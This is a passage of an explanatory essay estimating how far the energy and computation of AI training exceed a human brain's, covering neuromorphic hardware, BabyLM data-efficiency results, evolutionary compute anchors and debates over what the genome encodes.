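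The largest estimated saving for language models comes from a simulation in a 2025 paper by Nathan Leroux and colleagues, which *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond* (2026) cites. They designed analog memory for attention, the step in which a language model compares each new token with the earlier ones. They estimated that it would cut the energy of that step by a factor of up to 10,000 compared with a GPU, with text quality similar to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. The saving applies only to attention, so if attention takes a third of a model's energy, even eliminating that use would reduce the total by only a third.

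Neuromorphic chips don't stand out in peak operations per joule. A table in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists SpiNNaker2 at 6.4 trillion, which is between Blackwell and Rubin at 8 bits. SpiNNaker2 is made with an older and cheaper manufacturing process, so a version made with the newest process might well surpass them.

Size is a harder problem. According to the survey of AI accelerators, a Loihi 2 chip holds up to 120 million synapses, so 1e14 synapses would take more than 800,000 chips. Hala Point, Intel's largest system, has 1,152. *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) reports that programmable resistor-grid analog chips are even smaller, with fewer than 100 million parameters each.

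Most neuromorphic chips also can't train the networks they run. Users train a network on GPUs and then load it onto the chip, so the chip reduces the energy needed to run the network but not the large amount needed to train it.

### Mortal computation

In 2022 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, coined the term "mortal computation" for a more radical way of using analog hardware. Ordinary software is immortal in that it outlives any machine it runs on. A trained network is a list of numbers, and it gives the same answers on any chip that follows the same instructions. This takes extra energy, because each transistor has to switch reliably enough for every chip to behave identically.

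Hinton proposed that engineers could make cheap analog devices that all differ slightly, and let each device learn to work with its own parts. If one resistor passes 5 percent too much current, learning lowers the weights around it slightly to compensate. He thought this might be the only way to run a network with a trillion parameters on a few watts.

The weights that such a device learns include corrections for its own faults. Copying them to a second device brings over corrections for faults that it doesn't have, just as a marksman who has learned that his rifle pulls to the left will miss if he aims the same way with another one. When the first device breaks, what it learned is therefore lost.

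Training is also harder. The usual method for artificial networks calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the final error, which requires an accurate description of every part in between. Nobody has such a description for a device with many unknown quirks. Hinton suggested a learning procedure that doesn't need one, but he tested it only on small problems.

What one mortal device has learned can still be transferred to another by training the second until its outputs match the first's, much as a student learns from a teacher without copying the teacher's synapses. This takes far longer than copying a file, and some of what was learned is lost each time. A thousand copies of one digital network can also train on different books and then combine the changes to their weights, whereas people have to tell each other what they read.

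Most analog and neuromorphic chips today avoid the problem because their weights are trained on a GPU, and the user can load the same weights onto another chip, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. *Physical Foundation Models* considers the opposite of Hinton's approach, analog hardware with most or all of a trained model's weights built in permanently. A factory could make any number of copies, but their owners could change little or nothing of what the model had learned.

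Mortal hardware would put a small group at a serious disadvantage. Anyone with a suitable computer can now download a model that a large company spent millions of dollars training and start using it the same day. An owner of mortal hardware would save on electricity, which is already cheap, but would have to train every device separately.

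## How much of the training gap is hardware and how much is learning

Analog and neuromorphic chips mostly save energy when running a trained network, but the brain's biggest advantage is in training. Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, took about 100,000 times as much energy to train as a brain uses from birth to age 20. This may be partly because chips do less computation per joule than neurons, and partly because the training method needs more computation than a child's brain does.

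### Splitting the gap

The two parts multiply:

*energy ratio = (training FLOP ÷ lifetime learning compute) × (brain FLOP per joule ÷ chip's delivered FLOP per joule)*

Lifetime learning compute is the brain's FLOP/s multiplied by the number of seconds from birth to adulthood, about 6.3e8 over 20 years. The first bracket is the learning factor, which would equal 1 if training the model took as much computation as growing up. The second is the hardware factor, which would equal 1 if the chip and the brain did the same amount of computation per joule.

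*Power & grid demand*, a web page that reposts Epoch AI data, lists Grok 4's training at about 5e26 FLOP, the largest run on the page. In July 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gave around 1e26 FLOP for recent leading models, so Grok 4 remains a fair example of a very large run.

The other input is the chip's delivered efficiency. xAI trained Grok 4 on H100 chips. Epoch AI multiplies their 700-watt maximum by 2.03 for the other equipment in the data centre and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, then takes three quarters of the result because the average draw is below the maximum. That comes to about 1,280 watts per chip. A chip running at half its 16-bit peak does 5e14 FLOP/s, so it delivers about 4e11 FLOP per joule. Then:

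- 5e26 FLOP ÷ 4e11 FLOP per joule = 1.25e15 joules, or about 350,000 MWh, to train Grok 4
- 3.5 MWh, or 1.26e10 joules, to run a brain for 20 years
- 1.25e15 ÷ 1.26e10 = about 100,000

The table splits this total for three estimates of the brain's speed.

| Brain's assumed FLOP/s | Lifetime learning compute | Learning factor | Hardware factor | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 6.3e21 FLOP | 80,000 | 1.25 | 100,000 |
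| 1e15 | 6.3e23 FLOP | 800 | 125 | 100,000 |
| 1e17 | 6.3e25 FLOP | 8 | 12,500 | 100,000 |

The last column is the same in every row because the brain's FLOP/s cancels. A higher estimate increases the brain's lifetime computation, which shrinks the learning factor, and increases its computation per joule by the same proportion, which raises the hardware factor. The total gap is the model's training energy divided by the brain's lifetime energy use. The disagreement over how fast the brain computes therefore affects how the gap is split between hardware and learning, but not its size.

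The split between hardware and learning matters a great deal to a small group. If the brain does the equivalent of 1e13 FLOP/s, nearly the whole gap is in the learning, and someone who understood the brain's method could close it on ordinary chips. If it does 1e17, a perfect copy of the method would reduce the computation only eightfold, and the rest of the gap would remain until hardware improved. At Byrnes's estimate of 1e14, learning accounts for a factor of 8,000 and hardware for a factor of 12.5.

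The split also depends on software, since Carlsmith's figures are only estimates of how much computation would be enough to match the brain. If a better algorithm did the same work with 1e14 FLOP/s instead of 1e15, a factor of ten would move from hardware's share of the gap to learning's, even though neurons and chips hadn't changed. Part of the apparent advantage of the brain's substrate may therefore reflect our ignorance of what neurons compute.

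*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) derives a similar split from thermodynamics. The paper divides a machine's power by its score on a set of tasks and derives a minimum for that ratio. The minimum falls if the hardware wastes less energy, or if each irreversible operation (one that erases information, as in Landauer's principle) contributes more to the score. The derivation assumes that a machine's intelligence is at most proportional to the number of such operations, and Perrier doesn't estimate either quantity for a brain. But dividing by a score is a reminder that the figure of 100,000 compares two learners with very different abilities.

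### How firm the total is

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used 310,000 MWh, based on 246 million hours of H100 time. Dividing that by 3.5 MWh gives 88,000, close to the 100,000 above. The two results agree partly because the 4e11 FLOP per joule behind the earlier one uses Epoch's allowances for servers and cooling. Epoch's figures for both computation and chip time also rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch describes as "often vague".

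Using a different model or counting the child's whole body would probably change the ratio more than that uncertainty does. *Power & grid demand* lists GPT-5 at about 6e25 FLOP, roughly an eighth of Grok 4's total, which would lower the ratio to about 12,500 on the same hardware. Counting the child's whole body at 100 watts lowers Epoch's 88,000 to about 18,000.

The gap shrinks much further if we count all the energy a person uses. Ostrovsky says that training Grok 4 took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, including fuel for cars, heating and factories as well as electricity. The same energy would cover 200 Americans from birth to age 20. A factor of 200 is still large, but it is much smaller than 88,000. It leaves out the energy used to make the chips.

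The ratio would be higher if it included experiments. In Ostrovsky's chart of three AI companies, OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training run accounts for less than a quarter of each company's research and development computing. If xAI's share was similar, the whole effort behind Grok 4 used more than four times the energy of the final run. Those experiments are part of discovering a design, and a group that already had the design wouldn't have to repeat them.

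### Words heard and words read

To judge how much better the brain learns, we need evidence that doesn't depend on an estimate of its FLOP/s. The amount of data it learns from is a good candidate, because researchers can count the words a child hears without knowing what a synapse computes.

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Developers trained BERT, a small language model by today's standards, on more than 3 billion words, and now train large models on trillions. Even if a child heard 100 million words, one trillion would be 10,000 times as many, and 10 trillion would be 100,000 times as many.

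It would be easy to conclude that the learning factor must also be at least 10,000, which would favour the first row of the table. But the learning factor measures computation, and computation is the number of words multiplied by the computation spent on each. Suppose that a person hears 100 million words in 20 years and that Grok 4 read 10 trillion, which is a guess. Grok 4 then spent about 5e13 FLOP per word, while the brain's figure depends on its speed:

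| Brain's assumed FLOP/s | Brain's FLOP per word heard | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1e13 | 6.3e13 | about the same |
| 1e15 | 6.3e15 | about 125 times as much |
| 1e17 | 6.3e17 | about 12,500 times as much |

All three rows are compatible with a person learning from 100,000 times fewer words. The brain might have a method for learning far more from each sentence with the same computation, or it might put far more computation into each sentence. A small group could benefit greatly from such a method, but it might save no computation if the brain is just doing more per sentence.

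### Language models on a child's ration

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to find out how well a language model can learn from only as many words as a child hears. One track limits the training text to 100 million words and another to 10 million, which is about what a child hears in the first two to five years.

In the first year, the winning entries did better on the contest's tests than models trained on trillions of words, including Meta's Llama 2. Warstadt and colleagues credit the winners' architecture, which combined several recent improvements to the standard design. Many other teams tried to imitate childhood by giving the model easy text first and harder text later, but this mostly failed.

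Beating Llama 2 is weaker evidence that the large models waste most of their data than it sounds, because the tests covered a narrow set of skills, mainly grammar and language understanding. In a common type of test, the model gets two sentences that differ in one grammatical point and passes if it rates the correct one as more probable. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites the objection that people can judge a sentence without seeing an incorrect version beside it. The paper also finds that, even on tests of this kind, models trained on child-sized collections of text generally remain below human level.

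Bazin and colleagues also question how childlike the training is. The winner of the second challenge drew a third of its text from the contest's own collection, a third from educational web pages and a third from Cosmopedia, a set of machine-written texts. Only about 10 percent was speech addressed to children. The 2025 winner in the 10-million-word track used none at all. Its main innovation, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), was to adjust which words it hid during training. (Many small models learn by guessing hidden words, and this one spent less time on the easy guesses.)

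The models also read their text many times. The first two challenges set no limit on repetition, and the organisers argued that people also revisit in memory what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers did not justify treating this recall as similar to repeated reading. The current limit is ten passes, so a model in the larger track can read a billion words in total.

Even with this repetition, the models use far less computation than a child's brain. Training a model with 100 million parameters on a billion words takes less than 1e18 FLOP. A brain that does 1e15 FLOP/s would do that much in about a quarter of an hour, and one that does 1e13 FLOP/s would take about a day. BabyLM therefore tests what a machine can learn from about as many words as a child hears, with a tiny fraction of the child's computation. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell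 and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2024 entries with more computation tended to score higher, so some of the shortfall may come from the small computing budgets.

### Trading computation for data

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how much a model could learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited compute in *Pre-training under infinite compute*. They used 200 million tokens of web text. At two tokens per word, that is about 100 million words, roughly as many as a person encounters in childhood.

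The obvious approach is to use a larger model and read the text more often. This works up to a point. Then the model starts to overfit, which means that it memorises the particular text it has seen and gets worse at predicting new text. Kim and colleagues made two changes:

- They increased weight decay, a constant pull of every weight toward zero that discourages memorising. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one.
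- They trained several models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns, so the average is better than any single member.

They measured progress by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts new text. They estimated that with stronger weight decay alone, the loss would level off at 3.43 however large the model became. Averaging more and more models with 300 million parameters lowered that estimated floor to 3.34, and adjusting the settings for averaging lowered it to 3.27. They also estimated that the standard approach, even with unlimited computation, would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well as increasing both the size and the number of the averaged models.

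In a separate test, a model that already had general training used the new methods to train on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. It did better than one trained on 73 billion tokens of the same material with the usual settings, a 17.5-fold saving in data. This larger figure probably overstates what the new methods add to a well-tuned run, because the comparison was with ordinary settings.

Saving data this way takes much more computation. Developers who want the best model for a given amount of computation use about 20 tokens per parameter, so with 200 million tokens they would train a model with 10 million parameters and have it read everything once. The largest single model in the study had 1.4 billion parameters and read the text eight times, which takes about 1,100 times as much computation. Training several models and averaging them multiplies the computation again. The finished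 system can take much less computation to run, though. Kim and colleagues trained one small model to imitate an average of eight models, and it kept 83 percent of the benefit.

So a machine can use more computation to make up for less data, but these methods reduce the data it needs by a factor of only about five, while a child needs less data than a large model by a factor of 10,000 or more. It seems unlikely that the brain does the same thing as a language model with more computation. Something else must account for most of the difference, such as a better learning algorithm, what the child learns from sources other than words, or what it has inherited. This doesn't give a value for the learning factor, because a better algorithm could also need a lot of computation per word.

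### Sight, touch and conversation

A child's data includes much more than words. By a rough textbook figure, the eyes send the brain about a megabyte of information a second, which adds up to about 270 terabytes over 13 years of 16-hour days. Ten trillion words of training text, at six bytes per word, come to 60 terabytes. Counted in bytes, the child has received more data than the model.

There is less to learn than the raw byte count suggests, however, because one moment of looking at a kitchen is almost identical to the next. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes calculates that someone who permanently stored 100 bits a second would fill 10 gigabytes in 25 years, and at first he thought even that might be too much. His later limit of 100 gigabytes allows 1,000 bits a second, about one in 8,000 of the bits that arrive from the eyes.

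Children born blind also learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be essential to learning a language from 100 million words. But they still have touch, movement and people who respond to them.

Until 2025, BabyLM had separate tracks for models that learned from images as well as text and for models that learned by interacting with a larger "teacher" model. Choshen and colleagues report that no entry with images beat the organisers' own baseline models, and that no interactive entry beat the best text-only ones. The organisers have since merged both tracks into the main contest, partly because so few teams entered them.

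This is weak evidence against the value of experience. The contest's image collection consists of captioned still pictures, and a model trained on three million of them can't pick up a cup to find out whether it is full. The results show that nobody in the contest has found an easy way to improve language learning with extra sensory input. For now, the claim that bodily experience explains children's efficiency is plausible but mostly untested.

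### What a model knows that a person doesn't

Grok 4's training also gave it far more knowledge than any 20-year-old has. A large language model can answer questions about tax law, organic chemistry and medieval history, often in dozens of languages. If that knowledge equals the educations of 1,000 different people, the energy gap per education falls from 88,000-fold to 88-fold.

Byrnes mentions Kim Peek, who is said to have memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. At 100,000 words each, that is 900 million words, about nine times what a person hears in 20 years but less than a ten-thousandth of the 10 trillion words assumed for Grok 4.

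A small group that needed only a good software engineer could in principle train a narrower model on much less text, leaving out subjects like medieval history. This would work only if a model's general ability can be separated from its breadth, and there is some evidence that it can't. Large models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the user's request, a skill called in-context learning. Choshen and colleagues say developers have found it hard to produce this skill in models of BabyLM size. Current models may become flexible only by training on a wide range of text, in which case they couldn't have general ability without the extra knowledge.

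Byrnes thinks people's main advantage is being able to work out how to do unfamiliar tasks. He attributes this to the way brains learn rather than to the amount they store. On that view, dividing the gap by 1,000 educations overrates the model, because it accounts for facts but not for the ability that matters most.

### Training compared with running

The brain's FLOP/s also cancels out of the ratio of training computation to running computation, because the same brain does the learning and the work. Byrnes puts the human ratio at about 20, since raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate of "several hundred million" by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy.

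Models in 2026 seem to fall between the two. Ostrovsky gives about 1e26 FLOP for training a leading model and roughly 1e14 for a typical chatbot response. A copy producing one response every ten seconds would produce about 3.2 million a year, using 3.2e20 FLOP. Training would use as much computation as running that copy for about 300,000 years. That is far below Karnofsky's figure but about 15,000 times the human ratio. Models that reason at length use more computation per response, which would lower the ratio further.

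Part of the training gap comes from a business decision. A company that expects to serve millions of people can save money by training a smaller model for longer, because each response then costs less. Kim and colleagues note that developers now use up to 2,000 training tokens per parameter, although 20 would produce the best model for a given amount of training computation. For a model of fixed size, going from 20 to 2,000 multiplies the training computation by a hundred and leaves the computation needed to run it unchanged. A group that planned to run only a few copies would have no reason to do this.

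Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the economics of AI, has offered an explanation based on lifespan. If the rule of 20 tokens per parameter applied to a brain with 1e14 synapses, the brain would need 2e15 pieces of data, which would take about 6 million years to take in at ten a second. Early humans died of other causes long before then, so natural selection did not favor a childhood that long. The brain's ratio of data to synapses would then reflect a very large network that stops learning early, and an engineer who copied the algorithm might still choose to train it for much longer.

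Byrnes accepts some of this but doubts that it is most of the explanation, partly because of his low estimate of the brain's useful capacity. He also points out that people's skills often level off, whereas a learner with millions of years of improvement ahead of it would be expected to keep getting better. He sees little reason to expect a rule derived from language models to hold for the cortex, which he believes learns very differently.

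If Byrnes is right that a machine could have a ratio near 20, anyone who could run such a system for 20 years could also have trained it from scratch, so training would no longer be a separate barrier. He draws this conclusion for a gaming PC.

### Forethought's estimate of room for better software

Forethought has tried to estimate how far better software could go in total. Its 2025 note concludes that software could make computation about a trillion times as productive before reaching physical limits, with a range from a billion to a quadrillion. It gets there in two steps:

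1. It assumes that a person's lifetime learning takes 1e24 FLOP and that training GPT-6, then a future model, would take 1e29. If the computation in each were equally useful, the model would be 100,000 times less efficient than a person.
2. It adds a further factor of 10,000 to 10 billion for improvements beyond the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, evolution searched blindly, and the brain had to satisfy biological constraints that software doesn't have.

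The first step uses a projected figure of 1e29 FLOP, which Forethought got by assuming that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. Grok 4 was trained with 5e26 FLOP, which is 200 times less, so starting from Grok 4 would give a 500-fold gap between the model and the brain and leave less waste to remove.

The second step contributes most of the trillion and has the weaker support. Its range comes from Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). In a comment under the paper, one of the authors explained that they had interviewed people about possible gains beyond the brain's level and asked them to guess the size. The author called the resulting limits "especially speculative" and accepted that a much wider range would be reasonable.

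Only the first step uses the brain as evidence, since nobody has observed a learner more efficient than a person. Its result depends heavily on the brain's FLOP/s. The 1e24 FLOP figure assumes that a brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s for about 30 years. At 1e17 FLOP/s, the lifetime figure rises to 1e26, and Grok 4's training used only five times as much. At 1e13 FLOP/s, it falls to 1e22, and the training used 50,000 times as much.

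## What evolution supplied before learning begins

Estimates of lifetime learning compute count from birth, but a newborn's brain is already the product of more than half a billion years of natural selection acting on nervous systems. A critic can therefore say that childhood is only the last stage of training, like the short final run in which a developer adjusts a mostly trained network for one job. Grok 4 started from random numbers, so on this view it is unfair to compare its training with a childhood. Altman made roughly this point when he included evolution in the energy needed to train a human.

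How much the objection matters depends on what newborns inherit from evolution, and on whether an engineer would have to repeat evolution's search to get it.

### The computation in 600 million years

Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation the search took. (TAI is transformative AI, which in her draft could raise world economic growth about tenfold.) She adds up what all animal brains have done since the first neurons:

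- 600 million years = about 1e16 seconds
- 1e21 animals alive at a time × 1e4 FLOP/s each = 1e25 FLOP/s
- 1e16 seconds × 1e25 FLOP/s = 1e41 FLOP

The typical animal in this sum is a nematode, a tiny worm. Estimates of the number alive today run from 1e20 to 1e22, and the figure of 1e4 FLOP/s per worm is based on the best-studied species, which has about 7,500 synapses. Cotra chose worms because tiny animals have probably always been this common, while people were rare until recently. Today's humans, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, come to about 7e24 FLOP/s, close to the worms' total.

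The result is 200 trillion times the computation used to train Grok 4. At the 1e12 FLOP per joule that Sharma assumes for chips in 2026, it would take as much energy as the Earth receives from sunlight in about 18,000 years.

Cotra says she did not investigate these numbers very thoroughly. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a mentorship programme, checked her total by starting from the solar energy reaching Earth. They converted energy into FLOP at the human brain's rate and at the whole body's rate, which gave upper limits of 6e40 and 2e40, both a little below Cotra's 1e41. But if the brain does 1e15 FLOP/s, all the sunlight of those 600 million years could have powered millions of times more computation than these limits. The limits therefore depend on how small a share of the sunlight they assume reached the animals,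 so agreement within a factor of five supports Cotra's total less than it seems to.

The 1e41 figure covers only the animals' neurons. Anyone who reran evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the animals' world. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes disagreement about how much computation that would add. One contributor suggests that the animals could play fairly simple games for an extremely long time. But even simple games might take more computation than the worms. A worm accounts for only 10,000 operations per second, while the processor in a Super Nintendo ran at 3 million cycles per second, so hundreds of worms would have to share each game to keep the games from taking more computation than the worms.

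1e41 FLOP is still probably far more than engineers would need. Food supply determined how many worms were alive, and a search for intelligence might have needed far fewer. Survival is also a poor test of intelligence, since a clever animal can die in a landslide. Cotra points to AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained with about 1e23 FLOP to play the strategy game StarCraft II. She estimates that all the animals on Earth together do that much computation in a hundredth of a second. If engineers were no better at searching than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like creatures.

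She gave a 10 percent chance that training a transformative system with 2020 methods would take roughly as much computation as evolution did, and another 10 percent that it would take more.

### Less than a gigabyte

Whatever the search cost, its result had to fit into a genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compares the size of the human genome with the size of a complete list of the brain's connections. A letter of DNA can take four values, which is two bits, and each synapse again needs a 37-bit address:

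- 3e9 letters × 2 bits = 6e9 bits, or 750 megabytes
- 1e14 synapses × 37 bits = 3.7e15 bits, or about 460 terabytes

A full list of the brain's connections would be about 600,000 times too big for the genome, a mismatch Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. It would exist even if all of our DNA dealt with the brain, and much of it deals with the rest of the body.

The ratio overstates the problem somewhat, because real wiring is more regular than a random list. *Constructive connectomics* estimates that a naive list of a mouse brain's connections would take roughly 10 terabytes, but notes that such a list could also describe many arrangements that no growing brain could produce. A rule can be much shorter than the wiring it creates. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

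Regular wiring still doesn't make the comparison with a final training run valid. A developer who adapts an existing network starts with all its learned weights. DeepSeek-V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, almost 900 times the size of the human genome, so evolution can't have given newborns anything like that. Most of what a person has learned by age 20 is not in the DNA in any form.

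Genome size also doesn't explain why people are clever. Mice have about as much DNA as people do, and the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much. So the question is what the human genome's 750 megabytes contain, and Zador and Byrnes give different answers.

### What animals can do at birth

Zador thinks most animal behaviour comes from the genome. Spiders can hunt from birth and colts can walk within hours, so neither has time to learn from millions of examples. Deer mice provide better evidence because researchers have separated inheritance from upbringing. Closely related species dig very different burrows, and when mothers of one species raise the pups of another, the pups still dig like their biological parents.

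Natural selection should favour animals born with most of their adult ability. Suppose that one species has 98 percent of its adult ability at birth, while a rival starts at 50 percent and needs a month to reach the same adult level. The first will outcompete the second because more of its young survive the month. Learning is worth the delay when the genome can't encode the information an animal needs. A fruit-eating animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

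Zador argues that people combine inherited circuits with learning. Infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, and then learn which face belongs to whom. He suggests that inherited circuits speed up language learning in the same way. Training an artificial network therefore has to provide what people get from both evolution and childhood learning, and he proposes, half seriously, to rename supervised learning "supervised evolution".

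He and three colleagues later tested whether useful skills can pass through a bottleneck (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024, *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*). They used a small network as the genome. It takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, trained the small one to reproduce the large one's weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle. Then they tested rebuilt networks that had received no further training. Guessing would score 10 percent on either of the two tasks they used.

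| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score before further training | Score of a fully trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 600,000 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

About 2,000 numbers were enough to produce a network that could read digits "at birth". *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar result for recurrent networks, in which signals loop back, on two other small tasks.

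These results support Zador's claim that a short code can carry a skill. They give less support to his other claim, that inherited structure makes animals learn fast. The rebuilt photograph networks started further along the same learning curve as ordinary ones but, to the researchers' surprise, improved no faster. A network with inherited digit skills was slightly slower than a random one to learn pictures of clothing, perhaps because it first had to forget the digits. In one exception, the first two layers of a photograph network helped with reading house numbers, and they helped more after compression than when copied directly. The networks are tiny, though, and a human brain would need compression hundreds of times greater than the largest achieved here.

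### A cortex that starts out useless

Byrnes objects that Zador treats all parts of the brain alike. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, he proposes that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume starts out producing signals that help its owner no more often than chance, and that these signals become useful only through learning. That 90 percent is mainly the cortex, the cerebellum at the back of the head and the striatum beneath the cortex. Most of the rest is the brainstem and the hypothalamus, which work from birth.

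Byrnes thinks the cortex inherits a learning algorithm, a large-scale wiring plan and settings such as how fast each area learns, so it isn't a blank slate. He compares it to a new memory stick, which has carefully designed circuits but no files. He therefore rejects the phrase "evolutionary pretraining" because it implies that the cortex starts with some files already saved.

Animals that are competent at birth don't settle the dispute, because Byrnes can credit their skills to the brainstem. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes them run. *Complex computation from developmental priors* gives the human example of babies recognising face-like shapes in the womb, before they have seen any faces. But the brainstem has its own visual system, which, according to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, includes a hardwired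 face detector. Byrnes also cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who hold that the cortex doesn't control a newborn's eyes, face or limbs and slowly takes over during the first year and beyond.

Evidence for innate abilities is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns copy an adult who sticks out his tongue, and a three-month-old has already had 4 million waking seconds in which to learn.

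The uniformity of the cortex is better evidence for Byrnes's view. The areas that handle vision, sound, movement and language differ in thickness and cell shape, but the differences are gradual, and he thinks the areas all run much the same algorithm. Zador also notes that the visual and auditory areas have similar wiring. One general learning algorithm could learn all these jobs if each area received different inputs. Byrnes can't see how the areas could be so alike if evolution had built a different skill into each. A critic could reply that two artificial networks with the same layout can hold completely different weights, so similar wiring doesn't rule out inherited knowledge. The digit experiment strengthens this reply by showing how few numbers can specify a built-in skill.

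The cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, more than half of the brain's neurons, which seem to mix incoming signals in many different combinations. Byrnes thinks their exact connections are random within each small cluster. If so, genes could not specify what a given cell's signal means, and the cells that receive it would have to learn. Natural selection then could not have built in a skill that depends on these signals, however useful it would be. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in this kind of wiring, but Byrnes isn't sure the same is true of vertebrates.

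Infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage, and some people live independently and hold jobs with no cerebellum. Byrnes mentions these cases as a sign that general intelligence doesn't need all of the brain's inherited complexity. They show that healthy tissue can sometimes take over from damaged tissue, as one would expect from a general learner. But the healthy tissue has the same inherited algorithm, so these cases don't show that inheritance is unimportant.

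Byrnes is confident mainly because he has assumed learning from scratch for years and kept finding good explanations of other facts about the brain, which is hard for anyone else to check. Still, the evidence suggests that Zador is right about spiders and mostly right about newborns, while Byrnes is closer to the truth about the cortex, which is responsible for most of what people call intelligence.

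### The inherited teacher

If the cortex learns from scratch, it needs signals that mark what is worth learning. Byrnes attributes these signals to the brainstem and hypothalamus, which Asterisk's essay describes as a teacher that evolution built inside the same brain as the learner. They reward food and warmth, but also play, exploration and attention to faces and voices. Beavers may get a reward for picking up sticks. Differences in these rewards would explain how animals with similar cortex learn such different things.

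The essay cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what one would expect if evolution put most of its detailed instructions in those regions and left the cortex fairly generic.

Adam Marblestone, who works on neuroscience and AI, takes a similar position in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The transcript's first chapter is titled "The brain's secret sauce is the reward functions, not the architecture". When Patel asks how people become so capable from so little data, Marblestone says this might be "the quadrillion-dollar question".

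An engineer who copied the cortex's learning algorithm might therefore get a system that learns poorly. The algorithm would also need a set of rewards, which could be harder to copy because natural selection did not favor simple ones.

### Finding the algorithm and using it

Zador and Byrnes agree that the inheritance is small, and this matters more for the cost of AI than their disagreement. Evolution ran its search once. Parents have since passed on the result with almost no added computation, and no child has to repeat any of the 1e41 operations. Those operations therefore count toward the computation needed to develop human intelligence in the first place, but not toward training each additional person.

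The human genome is public, so in a sense engineers already have the result of evolution. Its 750 megabytes take about a minute to download. But only a living cell can carry out its instructions, and nobody knows how to work out a learning algorithm from the sequence.

Compression doesn't reduce the computation needed for the search either. To get their 2,000 numbers, Shuvaev and colleagues had to train the 600,000-weight network over and over. They still had a big advantage over evolution, because their training method calculates which way to change each number, while natural selection relies on random changes, only some of which survive.

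Cotra also estimated the cost of a search that engineers run directly on designs the size of a genome. She assumes one parameter for each of the 7.5e8 bytes, a model that runs at 1e16 FLOP/s, and trials that each last about five years of the model's experience, because it takes that long to find out whether something is a good learner. With one trial per parameter:

- 1e16 FLOP/s × 1.6e8 seconds × 7.5e8 trials = 1.2e33 FLOP

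Her full calculation gives a median of about 3e33. That is 30 million times less than evolution used, but 6 million times more than Grok 4's training, so no company could pay for it, let alone a small group.

She doubted that researchers could soon set up such a search. Each parameter would have to control millions of operations per step, compared with 1 to 100 in an ordinary network, and designing such a system would require a much better understanding of how brains develop. She also applied the method to mice, whose genome is the same size. It implied that a small model able to learn a new video game in an hour would have cost only about $2.25 million to train in 2020. Nobody had trained one, and she counted that as substantial evidence against the idea.

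Engineers may not need to repeat evolution's search if they can study the brain it produced. Byrnes thinks neuroscientists could work out the cortex's learning algorithm, because it should be far simpler than anything it learns. People invented quantum mechanics, which is nothing like the problems their ancestors faced. He can imagine them doing that with a general method based on regularities such as "things are often composed of other things", but not with a huge collection of special tricks. Where the details are complicated, researchers could copy them from the brain.

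The failure to simulate the worm *C. elegans* from its wiring map may be only weak evidence against this plan, because the worm may be a poor guide to the human brain. Shuvaev and colleagues calculate that a full table of the worm's connections takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million. The genome is therefore large enough to specify every connection separately, so the worm's brain could be a collection of special-purpose mechanisms. The human genome is too small to specify the cortex's connections this way.

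Byrnes says the work could take 5, 20 or 100 years. Most of the money would go to microscopes and researchers' time rather than data centres. A small group wouldn't have to pay for this work itself, because anyone could use the algorithm once someone published it.

### What a model inherits from human text

Language models also have an inheritance, which they receive through their training data. Their weights start out random, so in that respect they begin with less than a newborn. But the training text was written by people whose brains evolution had shaped and who drew on knowledge collected by earlier generations. A sentence like "the cup fell off the table and broke" already divides the world into objects, causes and effects, so a model that learns to predict such sentences doesn't have to discover those divisions from raw sensation.

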